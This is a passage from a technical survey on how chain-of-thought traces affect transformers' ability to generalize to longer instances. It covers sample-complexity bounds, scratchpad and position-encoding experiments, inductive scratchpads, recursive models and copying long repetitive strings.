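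Visible traces also make the computation easier, which Joshi and colleagues consider perhaps their biggest advantage. The learner only has to find one function that fits all mT examples, whereas without traces it must also work out the hidden tokens. Their example is a rule that takes a weighted sum of the last d bits and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. A learner that sees the traces can find suitable weights in polynomial time. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA, no polynomial-time method can learn the rule from answers alone.

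### The sharper bounds of 2026

Joshi and colleagues left open whether the factor of log T was necessary. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that with visible traces, the number of examples need not depend on T. Their bound instead includes the *dual VC dimension*, d*, which can be exponentially larger than d. They also showed that when the learner sees only answers, the number of examples can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class of functions.

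*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies how many mistakes a learner makes when it receives questions one at a time. This approach also gives bounds that do not depend on T, but they use a measure of flexibility that is infinite even for some simple classes.

Li (2026) then found the best possible rate in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. Up to a constant factor, learning to reproduce whole traces exactly takes no more examples than learning a single next token takes in the worst case. This holds for traces of varying length and for any stopping rule, as long as the process always ends.

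Li's method is impractical because it has to consider every trace that any candidate function could produce, and repeat this for each new question. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* reaches the same rate with a simpler procedure when the vocabulary has two tokens. The procedure trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. A single predictor that fits the training traces can be wrong somewhere in a long trace, but different predictors tend to be wrong in different places, so the majority is usually right at every step. The number of predictors needed grows only with the logarithm of the trace length T. For 99% confidence, 18 are enough for traces of 1,000 tokens and 28 for traces of a million.

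For two tokens and an error rate of at most ε, the bounds compare as follows, leaving out constants, smaller logarithmic factors and the term for the confidence level:

| Source | Training data | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | answers only | d × T / ε |
| Joshi and colleagues | full traces | d × log T / ε |
| Hanneke and colleagues | full traces | d × d* / ε |
| Li | full traces | d / ε |
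| *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* | full traces | d / ε |

### Which test instances the guarantees cover

All these bounds assume that some function in the class produces every training trace without error, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. All except Li's version also assume that traces have the same length T in training and testing. "Independent of T" therefore means that learning to write 1,000-token traces requires no more training traces than learning to write 10-token ones. A learner trained on 10-token traces may still fail to write 1,000-token ones.

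Li's bound allows short and long traces in the same training set, but the error rate is still an average over that mixture. If 1% of the instances are long, a learner with an error rate of 1% may get every long one wrong. Reducing ε would fix this but require more examples, and some of them would have to be long instances with correct traces, which we hoped to do without.

If all the training strings have at most 20 bits, the guarantees do not distinguish the parity rule from a rule that matches it up to the 20th bit and then always writes 0, because both have zero error on the training distribution. Condition 3 requires training to select the parity rule, and more 20-bit examples cannot ensure that.

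## Scratchpad experiments on instances longer than the training ones

When several rules fit all the short instances, only an experiment can show which one a model learns. The usual test is to train one on instances up to some length and measure its accuracy on longer ones. Early tests with written traces gave conflicting results. Later work attributed much of the conflict to differences in how the traces recorded each step and how the models encoded token positions.

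### Addition, polynomials and programs

In 2021, Nye and colleagues took language models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters and trained them further on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits. They then tested the models on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models that answered directly failed completely at every size, while models that wrote out the carries improved steadily as they got larger.

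Nye and colleagues tested whether the extra text in training explained the gain. They took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them again to answer directly. The earlier training gave these models no significant benefit, which suggests that models have to write the steps at test time.

Two extra digits is a small extension, and the other experiments did not test longer instances. On polynomials of degree three or less, traces raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% after training, and from 8.8% to 20.1% with four worked examples in the prompt. On Python programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, traces solved 5.1% of the test tasks and direct prediction solved 10.3%. After about 17,000 model-written programs were added to the training data, traces solved 17.3% and direct prediction 5.1%. Also adding about 9 million examples of a single line of code, with the variables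 before and after it, raised the score with traces to 23.4%. These examples contained no traces, so practice on single steps seems to have improved whole traces.

### Parity and coin flips

In 2022 Anil and colleagues found that models trained on traces generalized poorly to longer instances. They trained LaMDA, a family of Google language models, to write the running parities of strings of up to about 20 bits, and tested it on strings of up to 40. They also trained it on short programs that repeatedly update true-or-false variables, with 3 to 8 operations in training and up to 19 in the test. On both tasks accuracy fell sharply beyond the training lengths, much as it did without traces.

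When the string was longer than those in training, the models made errors even in the early steps, at positions that training had covered. Anil and colleagues then added padding so that all inputs had the same number of tokens and the relevant bit was always at a familiar distance. Padding helped, but large errors remained, so premature stopping and unfamiliar distances were not the whole explanation.

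When the researchers masked everything except the next bit and the latest parity at every step, the models generalized perfectly to longer strings. Masking only the irrelevant bits of the question helped more than masking only the old parities. The models could therefore learn the four-entry parity table, but without the mask they could not reliably find the right bit in a longer string. The inductive scratchpad builds a similar restriction into the trace format, so that each new state depends only on the question and the latest state.

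Prompting gave better results than training. Anil and colleagues turned parity into a coin-flip story, as Wei and colleagues had, and put a few worked examples in the prompt of a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters. In one case, the model wrote a correct 20-step trace from examples with three flips. Its accuracy at such lengths was far better than guessing, though not near-perfect.

The wording may explain part of this success. Each flip in the question had a number and a name, as in "(4) Then Williams flips", and the trace repeated both, so the model could find the next flip by matching text, without counting positions. The model did badly on the same task when the wording was more artificial, even after further training with worked examples in the prompt. This training helped with the coin story, where the error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the trace, but it made little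 difference on the variable task.

### How a model marks positions

To find the right bit, a model needs information about token positions. Attention gives each earlier token a score and copies more from tokens with higher scores. The score is the dot product of two lists of numbers, a *query* from the current token and a *key* from the earlier one. The model multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. Most position encodings change either these lists or the score.

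Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared the common choices. The table gives a model that uses each one:

| Encoding | How position enters | Beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute (GPT-3) | The model adds a learned list for each position to the token's own list | No trained list exists |
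| Sinusoidal absolute (the 2017 transformer) | The same, but sine and cosine formulas supply the list | The formulas give lists that the model has never met |
| Relative bias (T5) | The model adds a learned number to the score for each range of distances | All distances above a threshold share one number |
| ALiBi (BLOOM) | The model subtracts an amount proportional to the distance from the score | The subtraction keeps growing |
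| Rotary (PaLM, LLaMA) | The model rotates query and key by angles proportional to their positions, so only their distance affects the score | Longer distances give unfamiliar rotations |
| None | Nothing | There is nothing to extend |

A transformer without a position encoding can still compute each token's position if tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Suppose that, at the t-th token, an attention head attends equally to all t tokens so far, and that some entry is 1 for the first token and 0 for the others. The average of that entry is 1/t, from which the next part of the layer can recover t.

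Kazemnejad and colleagues trained transformers with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks. For most tasks, they tested the models on instances up to twice the training length. Without a scratchpad, the models with no position encoding ranked best overall, followed by those with T5's relative bias. Models with rotary or sinusoidal encodings generalized poorly.

They then added traces to the arithmetic and reasoning tasks, with training lengths of up to 8 and test lengths of up to 16. Each step could contain five parts, which they switched on and off. For 53726 + 1917, the full version of the first step is:

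- the input, the digits 6 and 7
- the computation, in which 6 + 7 plus the carry makes 13, whose last digit is 3
- the output, 3
- the updated carry, 1
- the remaining input, 5372 + 191

Traces helped only on addition, regardless of which parts they included or which positional encoding the model used. This agrees with the earlier gain that Nye and colleagues saw on addition and the failure that Anil and colleagues saw on parity. The encoding still affected results on addition. The best models, which used T5's bias or no positional encoding, attended to both nearby and distant tokens. This makes sense for a step that needs both the latest carry and digits from the question. Models with ALiBi strongly favoured nearby tokens, while rotary and sinusoidal models spread their attention more evenly.

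Studies rank position encodings differently. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports that a single attention head with rotary encoding stayed almost perfect well beyond its training lengths, while one with learned absolute positions fell to near chance at the first unseen length. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that rotary encoding did worse than learned absolute positions. One likely reason is that they shifted the training examples randomly along the text window, so every position received some training.

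In a preliminary experiment with larger models, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters, each with a different position encoding, on code in texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and then trained them further on the small tasks. The three encodings performed identically. This seems to be because even the longer instances fitted easily within 1,024 tokens, so their positions were familiar from the earlier training. The choice of encoding may therefore matter less for a large model whose earlier training covered texts much longer than the trace it has to write.

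### One addition in two formats

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and changed the format of the task instead of the network. They put a letter before each digit to mark its column, which they call an *index hint*. The problem 381 + 619, with a leading zero to leave room for the answer, becomes a0b3c8d1 + a0b6c1d9. The model can write the answer, 1000, in either order:

| Format | Answer | What the first digit requires |
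|---|---|---|
| Usual order | a1 b0 c0 d0 | Checking whether a carry passes through all the columns |
| Reversed order | d0 c0 b0 a1 | Adding 1 and 9 |

In the usual order, the model has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. The first digit here is 1 only because the last column produces a carry and the other two columns, 8 + 1 and 3 + 6, pass it on. If the first number were 380, the sum would be 999 and the first digit would be 0. Longer numbers can have longer chains of carries.

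In the reversed order, the answer also serves as the trace. After writing 0 for column d, the model adds 8 and 1 for column c and must determine whether column d produced a carry. It did, because the 0 the model just wrote is smaller than 1 + 9. Each new digit depends on at most two columns of the question and one written digit, whether the numbers have 3 digits or 50. The model uses the letters to find those columns.

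The test numbers had 50 digits and a carry that ran through every column. In the reversed order, most runs were perfect once the training data included numbers of more than about 40 digits, while no run in the usual order generalized. Both orders did generalize to random numbers, which rarely have long chains of carries. Without the letters, accuracy was no better than chance on problems at least five tokens longer than those in training.

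A shallow network can still write the answer in the usual order by working out all the carries in parallel, as the circuit for addition shows, though this procedure is more complicated. When Zhou and colleagues included carry chains of every length in the training data, models using the usual order also generalized to 50 digits with long carries. With random training numbers, a model can do well by looking only a few columns ahead, but this shortcut fails on long chains.

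### Four ways to write the parity of 1101

The same differences appear in parity, for which researchers have tried several traces:

| Trace for 1101 | Study | Training and test lengths | Result on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 (parity after each bit) | Anil and colleagues | about 20, then 40 | Poor |
| 3, 1 (last digit of the number of 1s, then its parity) | Zhou and colleagues | up to 50 in the test | No significant generalization |
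| + a − b + d − (letter of each 1, with the parity before and after) | Zhou and colleagues | 30 or 40, then 50 | Some runs perfect from 30, all from 40 |
| even, odd, even, odd (alternating marks) | Kraus and colleagues | 30, then 60 | Robust |

The trace that writes 3 and then 1 is very short, but the model still has to count every 1 in a single pass before it can write the first token. Models learned the trace with letters faster, even though it is much longer. In that format the question reads a1b1c0d1. After the letter b, the model looks for the next 1, copies its letter, d, and flips the sign, so it never has to work out which bit is the fourth.

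Kraus and colleagues extended the comparison in 2026 using transformers with about 25 million parameters. Their alternating marks need no letters, because the model only has to compare the number of marks with the number of 1s. An ordinary trace failed under the same training. On rearrangements of five objects, where counting is not enough, labels called signpost tokens let models generalize to about 1.7 times the training length.

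These studies measured success in different ways. Zhou and colleagues trained 20 models for each setting and showed all the runs, while Kraus and colleagues reported the three that did best on validation data. Altabaa and colleagues, in their own length tests, reported the largest size that any of five runs reached for each setting. A best run shows that training can find a rule that works on longer instances, but not how often it will.

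A trace can also make generalization worse. Zhou and colleagues trained models to find the most frequent symbol in a list. Models that answered directly generalized well, and even those trained on lists of at most 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of about 50% on lists of 60. When the models had to write an intermediate list first, either sorted or in order of appearance, both that list and the final answer became less accurate on longer inputs. Attention can compare frequencies in parallel, so writing the list replaced an easy computation with a harder one.

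### The short-program conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed a general explanation based on RASP-L, a smaller version of RASP, which is a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Programs cannot contain loops, since one pass has a fixed number of layers. They can compare positions or move to an adjacent one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the question.

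Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer instances if three things hold:

1. One transformer can compute the correct next token at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes that computation.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer instances.

The underlying idea is that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. A good trace helps by turning a loop of n steps into n predictions, each made by the same short program. Reversing the digits of a sum shortens the program, and marking digit positions with letters removes the need for arithmetic on them.

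The conjecture also fits the results of experiments without traces. Models that learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Models trained only on sequences of the same length did not generalize at all. Models could copy lists longer than the training ones when every symbol was different, because each symbol then marks a unique place to continue from, but they failed when the lists contained only two distinct symbols.

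In another experiment, a transformer had to say whether 20 bits were all 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a model could ignore them and still make no training errors. Yet the trained model was right in every test where one of those five was 0. Checking the whole string for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, while ignoring the last five bits would make the program longer. The model learned the more general rule because it was also the simpler one for a transformer.

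The conjecture is of limited use for predicting success because nobody can reliably find the shortest program for a task, so failing to write a short one does not prove that none exists. It also gives no estimate of how far a model will generalize. Zhou and colleagues present it as a pattern in the results and do not claim that trained networks contain these programs.

Kraus and colleagues describe C-RASP, a related language based on counting. In 2025, Xinting Huang and others proved that transformers without position encodings generalize to longer instances of any task that has a C-RASP program. The proof assumes an idealized learner that fits the data perfectly and prefers simple solutions, and ordinary training may not behave that way. The alternating parity trace has a C-RASP program if the language also includes simple operations on positions, which corresponds to using absolute position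 encodings in the transformer.

### Whether training produces one shared step

If a model has learned one step that works at every length, examples of one length should help it with others. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring how many examples small networks need to learn running sums and rearrangements. They compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep everything they retain in an internal state.

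The experiments compared two kinds of trace for adding numbers modulo 5. For the numbers 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. In the first format, a transformer wrote these sums after the whole question. In the second, it output each sum at the position of the matching number, without reading it back later. With up to 20 numbers, it needed about 1,700 training examples for the first format and 2 million for the second. Reading the earlier sums back evidently made the task far easier to learn.

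Even so, the transformers showed little sign of learning a common step. They learned to solve instances of a single length fairly efficiently but needed much more data for a mixture of lengths. Training on one length helped little with others and sometimes made them harder to learn. Longer traces contain more examples of the step, as Joshi and colleagues' analysis assumes, but only the recurrent networks needed fewer training sequences when the sequences were longer. Networks that shared more of what they learned between lengths also generalized better to unseen lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each length. Labels like those Zhou and colleagues used might have encouraged more sharing, but Ebrahimi and colleagues' traces had none.

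A model that learns the step perfectly can still fail when it has to repeat the step on larger instances. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arranged the multiplication of two binary numbers as a grid in which every update uses only neighbouring cells. Several small networks learned to predict the next grid from random intermediate grids, for numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and all reached 100% accuracy on single updates. When they had to repeat the update on larger grids, the transformers among them fell to 0% accuracy, with or without position encodings.

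These networks passed grids of numbers from step to step instead of writing text, and the transformer had only 6,625 parameters, so the result bears only indirectly on language models. Still, Wei's explanation resembles what Anil and colleagues found with masking. A transformer divides its attention among all the cells, so a larger grid changes the result of a step even when the relevant cells are the same. A network with 321 parameters that used only each cell and its immediate neighbours made no errors in tests of up to 4,096 bits.

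## Making each step depend only on the current state

To continue from "third bit, parity 0", a model needs only that state and the question. In an ordinary trace, however, a transformer can also use every earlier state and the length of the trace so far. If a rule that uses this extra information fits all the training examples, the model may learn that rule instead of the step function, in which case condition 3 fails.

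### Rules that fit only short traces

Abbe and colleagues demonstrated this failure on the cycle task. They trained a transformer to write depth-first-search traces for 24-vertex graphs. In half of the training graphs, the two named vertices were six arrows apart on a single cycle. In the other half, they were on separate cycles, with the starting vertex on a cycle of six. Every correct training trace therefore took six steps. The test graphs were standard instances of the cycle task with n = 12, so a correct trace took 12 steps.

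At least two rules fit the training data:

- Follow the arrow from the latest vertex until it leads to the target or back to the start.
- Follow the arrows for six steps, then answer.

The model soon reached perfect accuracy on six-step graphs but failed on 12-step ones. The 12-step questions were no longer than the six-step ones, so unfamiliar positions in the question cannot explain the failure. Abbe and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the number of steps.

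The pattern is similar for running sums. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers to write them, but at twice the training length the models did about as well as guessing.

Recurrent networks cannot look back at earlier text, since they keep only an internal state. When they output a running sum at each number, they got nearly every answer right on inputs twice as long as those in training, at least for small moduli. They failed when they had to read the whole question before writing the sums. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the internal state was too small to hold all the numbers. Restricting a network to its current state therefore helps only if that state contains the information required for the next step.

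### The inductive scratchpad

The inductive scratchpad imposes a similar restriction on a transformer but keeps the question available. Abbe and colleagues add two special tokens to the trace, a start marker after the question and a separator between states. At each step, the model can read only the question, the latest state, and whatever it has written of the next state.

The simplest way to train this behaviour is to cut each trace into pairs of successive states. In the earlier example with the arrows a→d, d→c and c→a, the search from a to f gives these training examples:

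| Text the model reads | Text it learns to write |
|---|---|
| Question | a |
| Question, a | d |
| Question, d | c |
| Question, c | a, no |

Only the right-hand column counts towards the training error. A model trained this way cannot learn to stop after six steps, because its input contains no information about how many steps came before.

Abbe and colleagues used an equivalent method that keeps the trace in one sequence:

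1. Write each state except the last twice, once as the output of one step and once as the input to the next.
2. Group each input copy with the state that follows it.
3. Apply an attention mask, which lets tokens attend only to their own group and to the text before the start marker.
4. Leave the input copies out of the training error, so that each state counts once.
5. Restart the position numbers in every group, so that the twelfth step uses the same positions as the first.

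When the trained model writes an answer, a program can either delete the old states or mask them. To save work, language models store the keys and values they compute for earlier tokens. If the program masks state 4, the stored keys and values for state 5 may still contain information about it, because the model computed them while it could read state 4. The program therefore has to recompute them before the model writes state 6.

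With this format, a model trained on six-step paths generalized to the 12-step graphs. But the format both hides old states and reuses positions seen in training. Abbe and colleagues used learned absolute position encodings, so the ordinary model had no trained encodings for the later part of a 12-step trace. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

Abbe and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that relative position encodings achieve the same thing, even though successive states of equal length are always the same distance apart. First, the distance back to the question grows with every step. Second, attention that reaches all of the previous state also reaches further back. If each state has 10 tokens, the last token of a state must look back 19 places to reach the first token of the previous state. From the first token of a state, looking back 19 places also covers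 nine tokens of an older state that should be hidden.

### Parity and addition with explicit states

Even when old states are hidden, a model must still find the next bit, and masking experiments by Anil and colleagues suggest that this is the larger problem. For parity, Abbe and colleagues therefore put a pointer in the state. They also scattered the bits at random over 60 positions, so that training used all of them even when the strings were short.

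Here is the string 1101 scattered over eight places, numbered from 0, as _ 1 1 _ _ 0 1 _:

| State | Place | Bit | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 (end) | none | 1 |

To write state 3, the model finds the first bit after place 2, which is a 0 at place 5, and keeps the parity at 0. It does not need to track that this is the third bit.

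They tried two formats for addition. One works like the parity format, with pointers to the current digits, a carry and the part of the answer written so far. The other avoids pointers by rotating both numbers one place to the right at every step, so the digits to add are always the last ones. The question must contain random filler and an end mark before each number. For 29 + 57, with a slash as the end mark, the states are:

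| First number | Second number | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| fs/29 | ih/57 | nothing | 0 |
| 9fs/2 | 7ih/5 | 6 | 1 |
| 29fs/ | 57ih/ | 86 | 0 |

When both numbers end in a slash, the model writes the final answer. Here the question is the first state, and the model can no longer read it after completing the next state, so each state must contain both numbers in full.

Abbe and colleagues ran each experiment with 10 random seeds:

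| Task and format | Training length | Length reached |
|---|---|---|
| Parity with pointers | up to 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits, depending on the seed |
| Addition with pointers | up to 10 digits | 18 digits, or 20 with some seeds |
| Addition with rotation | up to 4 digits | 26 digits, or 30 with some seeds |

With the rotating format, the model reaches more than six times the training length, but the questions look less natural. Even the longest test numbers fit into the 30 places that the training questions used, so these results show that the model can repeat the step more times than in training, not that it can read longer questions.

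Abbe and colleagues compare the rotating format with earlier work by Shen and others, who used a similar trace without hiding old states. That model generalized from 10 digits to only 12 or 13. The comparison suggests that hiding old states helps, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

The letter labels that Zhou and colleagues used for parity also led to generalization, without hiding anything from the model. Both formats give the model an explicit way to find the next bit, which may matter more for this task than hiding the old parities.

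### Learning to ignore old text

A transformer can sometimes learn, without a mask, which text to ignore. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves this for a one-layer transformer without position encodings. The questions consist of clauses such as b = +a and c = −b, each defining one variable in terms of another. Gradient descent on short traces teaches the model to attend to the latest value and to the clause for the next variable.

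How far this generalizes depends on the task. The model can handle much longer instances than it was trained on when only one operation leads from any given value to any other, as in addition modulo 6, where only adding 2 turns 3 into 5. For rearrangements of five objects, the proof guarantees success only up to a constant multiple of the training length. Of the 120 rearrangements, 24 move the object in place 2 to place 4, so knowing where one object moved doesn't identify the rearrangement. The model then puts some of its attention on the wrong clauses, and this gets worse as the question grows.

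Experimental results matched both predictions. The variable names in these questions help the model find the right clause, much as the letters used by Zhou and colleagues help it find the right bit. A mask is therefore not always necessary, but without one, success depends on how sharply training focuses the model's attention.

### Subproblems in separate contexts

The inductive scratchpad suits tasks in which each new state replaces the previous one. In other tasks, the model has to leave work unfinished while it solves a smaller problem. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), it has to keep track of the pending addition of 1 while it computes the square.

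Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, handle this by letting a model call itself. When the model writes a call, a program pauses the current text and starts a new context that contains only the subproblem. When the model writes a return, the program deletes that context and adds only the answer to the paused one. The expression above needs three contexts:

| Context | Subproblem | Calls | Returns |
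|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add(square(double(2)), 1) | context 2 | 7 |
| 2 | square(double(2)) | context 3 | 6 |
| 3 | double(2) | none | 4 |

The arithmetic is modulo 10, so squaring 4 gives 6. The model that adds 1 to 6 does not have the 4 in its context. If every subproblem needs the original question, a variant of the method includes it in each context.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that recursive models can carry out computations whose number of steps is exponential in the length of the longest context. An ordinary trace would need an exponentially longer context, though the number of paused contexts in a recursive model may also be exponential. The proof covers what such a model can compute, not what it learns. In an experiment on 4×4 Go, small models trained on separate contexts generalized better to longer searches than models with ordinary traces.

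### Why the simplest rule can be the wrong one

The later paper *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether separate contexts also change which rule a model learns. It compares two learners trained on the same runs and the same correct next tokens. One reads the whole trace, including the text of finished subproblems, and the other reads only the current context.

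Their analysis assumes that a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits the training data. The *description length* of a rule is the number of bits needed to specify it, for example by storing a network's design and weights. There are at most 2^k rules of k bits, and a rule with a high error rate is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the chosen rule on new examples from the same distribution is therefore at most

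(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

where k is its description length and n is the number of independent examples. For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, this is about 0.7% at 99% confidence.

Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the whole trace can work out which text belongs to the current context and then apply the same rule as the recursive model. This requires a constant number of extra layers and increases the number of weights by at most a constant factor, so the bound on the number of examples also grows by at most a constant factor.

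But the bound applies only to new examples from the training distribution. A learner that reads the whole trace may find a rule that fits the training data as well as the intended one but is shorter. Yang and colleagues prove that if this rule is shorter than every rule that fits the data and reads only the current context, it must depend on irrelevant text.

Suppose the shorter rule gave the same answers when it received only the current contexts from the training data. It would then fit those contexts while being shorter than the shortest rule that fits them, which is impossible. So the rule gets at least one subproblem right within a training trace but wrong when the same subproblem appears alone.

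This strict gap in length cannot arise if every isolated context is also a training example by itself, because the rule then has to get those examples right too. Even so, a learner might choose a rule of the same length that fails in other surroundings. Actual training also does not find the shortest rule exactly, so the theorem explains how a learner can choose a shortcut but does not predict when it will.

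### The test on longer expressions

Yang and colleagues tested both models, six-layer transformers with about 10 million parameters, on expressions like the one above. Some functions in the expressions call themselves repeatedly, so a short expression can produce a long trace. When training and test expressions came from the same distribution, the recursive model needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, but the ordinary model matched it when given enough data.

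For the length test, no training trace had more than 595 tokens. The table gives the share of correct final answers:

| Trace length as a multiple of 595 tokens | Separate contexts | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
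| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The ordinary model's accuracy falls to about the level of guessing one of ten digits, but this does not prove that it learned a shortcut. Both models used learned absolute position encodings, so the ordinary model again had no trained encodings for the later parts of long traces. The recursive model mostly avoided this problem because each of its contexts starts from the first position.

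The recursive model's accuracy declines partly because some test expressions required contexts longer than 115 tokens, the longest in its training data. Without those expressions, its accuracy in the last row rises from 76.4% to 85.0%. The remaining errors must have another cause. Even a small error rate per step could matter, because these traces have about 3,000 tokens or more.

### Planted shortcuts

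Yang and colleagues checked what the ordinary model had learned by training it on data in which a clue in the trace always matched the answer, then giving it test expressions in which the clue no longer matched.

One construction uses expressions of the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is itself an expression. Suppose Z has the value 3. Squaring it twice gives 81, or 1 modulo 10. In training, Y is always 2 when Z is 3, so the answer is 3, the same as Z. A model that reads the whole trace can copy the 3 without doing the addition. If Y is 5 in the test, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The recursive model's outermost context contains only the 1 and the value of Y. The model cannot recover Z from the 1, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice.

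There were six such constructions, each with 300 test expressions:

| Clue in the trace | Separate contexts, correct | Ordinary trace, correct | Ordinary trace, followed the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an inner expression | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| Number used in an intermediate call | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Sum of the first three returned values | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Sum of the last three returned values | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
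| Sum of the positions at which a 0 was returned | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

The sums are modulo 10. The ordinary model got at least 99.7% of expressions from the training distribution right in every case, so it fit the data well. Its errors usually matched the clue, which is much better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in accuracy on long traces. But the experimenters planted these clues, and the results do not show how often ordinary training data contains similar ones.

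Separate contexts also do not remove every shortcut. In some variants that Yang and colleagues excluded from the comparison, the visible context still revealed the value of the inner expression, so the recursive model could learn the same shortcut as the ordinary one.

### Choosing what the state contains

Yang and colleagues' guarantee for the recursive model covers only contexts that appeared in training. If the model answers add(3, 4) correctly in training, it will also answer it correctly inside a larger expression, because it receives the same input in both cases. A subproblem that did not appear in training has to meet condition 6.

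It also assumes that the visible context contains everything needed to predict the next token. In the expression task, the rules for evaluating functions determine where each subproblem begins and what it returns. Abbe and colleagues likewise chose the pointers, carries and rotations by hand, and left designing traces automatically to future work. If the context omits necessary information, the task can become impossible. In another variant that Yang and colleagues excluded, the visible context did not determine which of two returned values was the answer. The recursive model could fail there even without a hidden shortcut.

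Many problems don't come already divided into steps that depend only on the current state. A detail in a long proof may seem irrelevant when a model writes it down but become necessary many steps later. One alternative is to let training determine what the model carries forward. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) uses a program that regularly clears a large model's context, keeping only the question and a short piece of recent text.

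## Copying the state and looking up earlier values

A model can carry a value forward by writing it again in every new state, as in the addition format that rotates both numbers and repeats all their digits. This requires copying a string exactly except for a small change. The model can also leave the value where it first appeared and look it up when a later step needs it, which requires finding the latest value among several outdated ones. If the operation a trace relies on stops working in longer text, condition 4 fails, even when the model has learned the step itself perfectly.

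### Copying a string that repeats itself

Transformers usually copy by matching content. An attention head finds an earlier place where the last few tokens also occur, and the model writes the token that came next there. This works at any length as long as that sequence of tokens occurs only once in the original. In the string abcabd, the pair ab is followed first by c and then by d, so matching pairs doesn't determine which letter to write after ab.

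Matching more tokens only postpones the problem to longer strings. There are 16 four-bit strings, and a 20-bit string contains 17 overlapping four-bit pieces, so at least one piece must appear twice. Shorter strings may have no repeats, so a rule that copies every training string perfectly can still fail on longer ones. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), transformers failed to copy strings when the repeated pieces were too long for this kind of matching. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot copy all binary strings of up to five bits if its position encoding depends only on the distances between tokens.

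When a model copies a run of 60 a's, it also can't tell from the last few tokens when to stop, because they look the same after 50 a's as after 60. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models to copy strings of lowercase letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but on strings made of long runs they sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped early.

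Guo and colleagues also proved that some networks cannot avoid this. Attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens, and in a long run of one letter it keeps adding the same number. Rounding eventually stops the total from changing, as with the 16-bit count that sticks at 256. After that, another letter in the run doesn't change the prediction, so a model that correctly writes the last letter then writes one more. The proof covers networks of any width that round after every addition and use either no position encoding or certain versions of ALiBi. It doesn't cover networks with rotary or sinusoidal encodings, but in experiments these also failed on long runs, even within the training range.

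A network can avoid the problem by copying according to position. Guo and colleagues designed a two-layer transformer that finds each token by its distance from a marker at the start of the string. It rotates the information that attention passes on by an angle that depends on the distance. Rotary encoding, by contrast, only changes how attention divides its weight among tokens, which makes no difference when all the tokens carry the same information.

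Rotations with different periods together identify the distance. With periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens, a distance of 17 leaves the remainders 2, 3, 6 and 4, and no other distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 leaves the same four remainders. Trained networks of this kind copied almost perfectly up to about 5,005 tokens, including lengths beyond their training range. Just past 5,005 tokens, accuracy fell sharply on random and moderately repetitive strings.

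### Finding the latest of several values

Suppose a trace contains x = 3, then x = 5, then x = 8, and the next step uses x. An attention head looking up x finds all three entries and, if they match equally well, returns a mixture of 3, 5 and 8. To return 8, the head has to use position to favour the latest entry, but that entry may be five tokens back in one instance and 5,000 in another. The number of outdated values also grows with the number of steps. A running total that changes at every step has 9 after 10 steps and 999 after 1,000.

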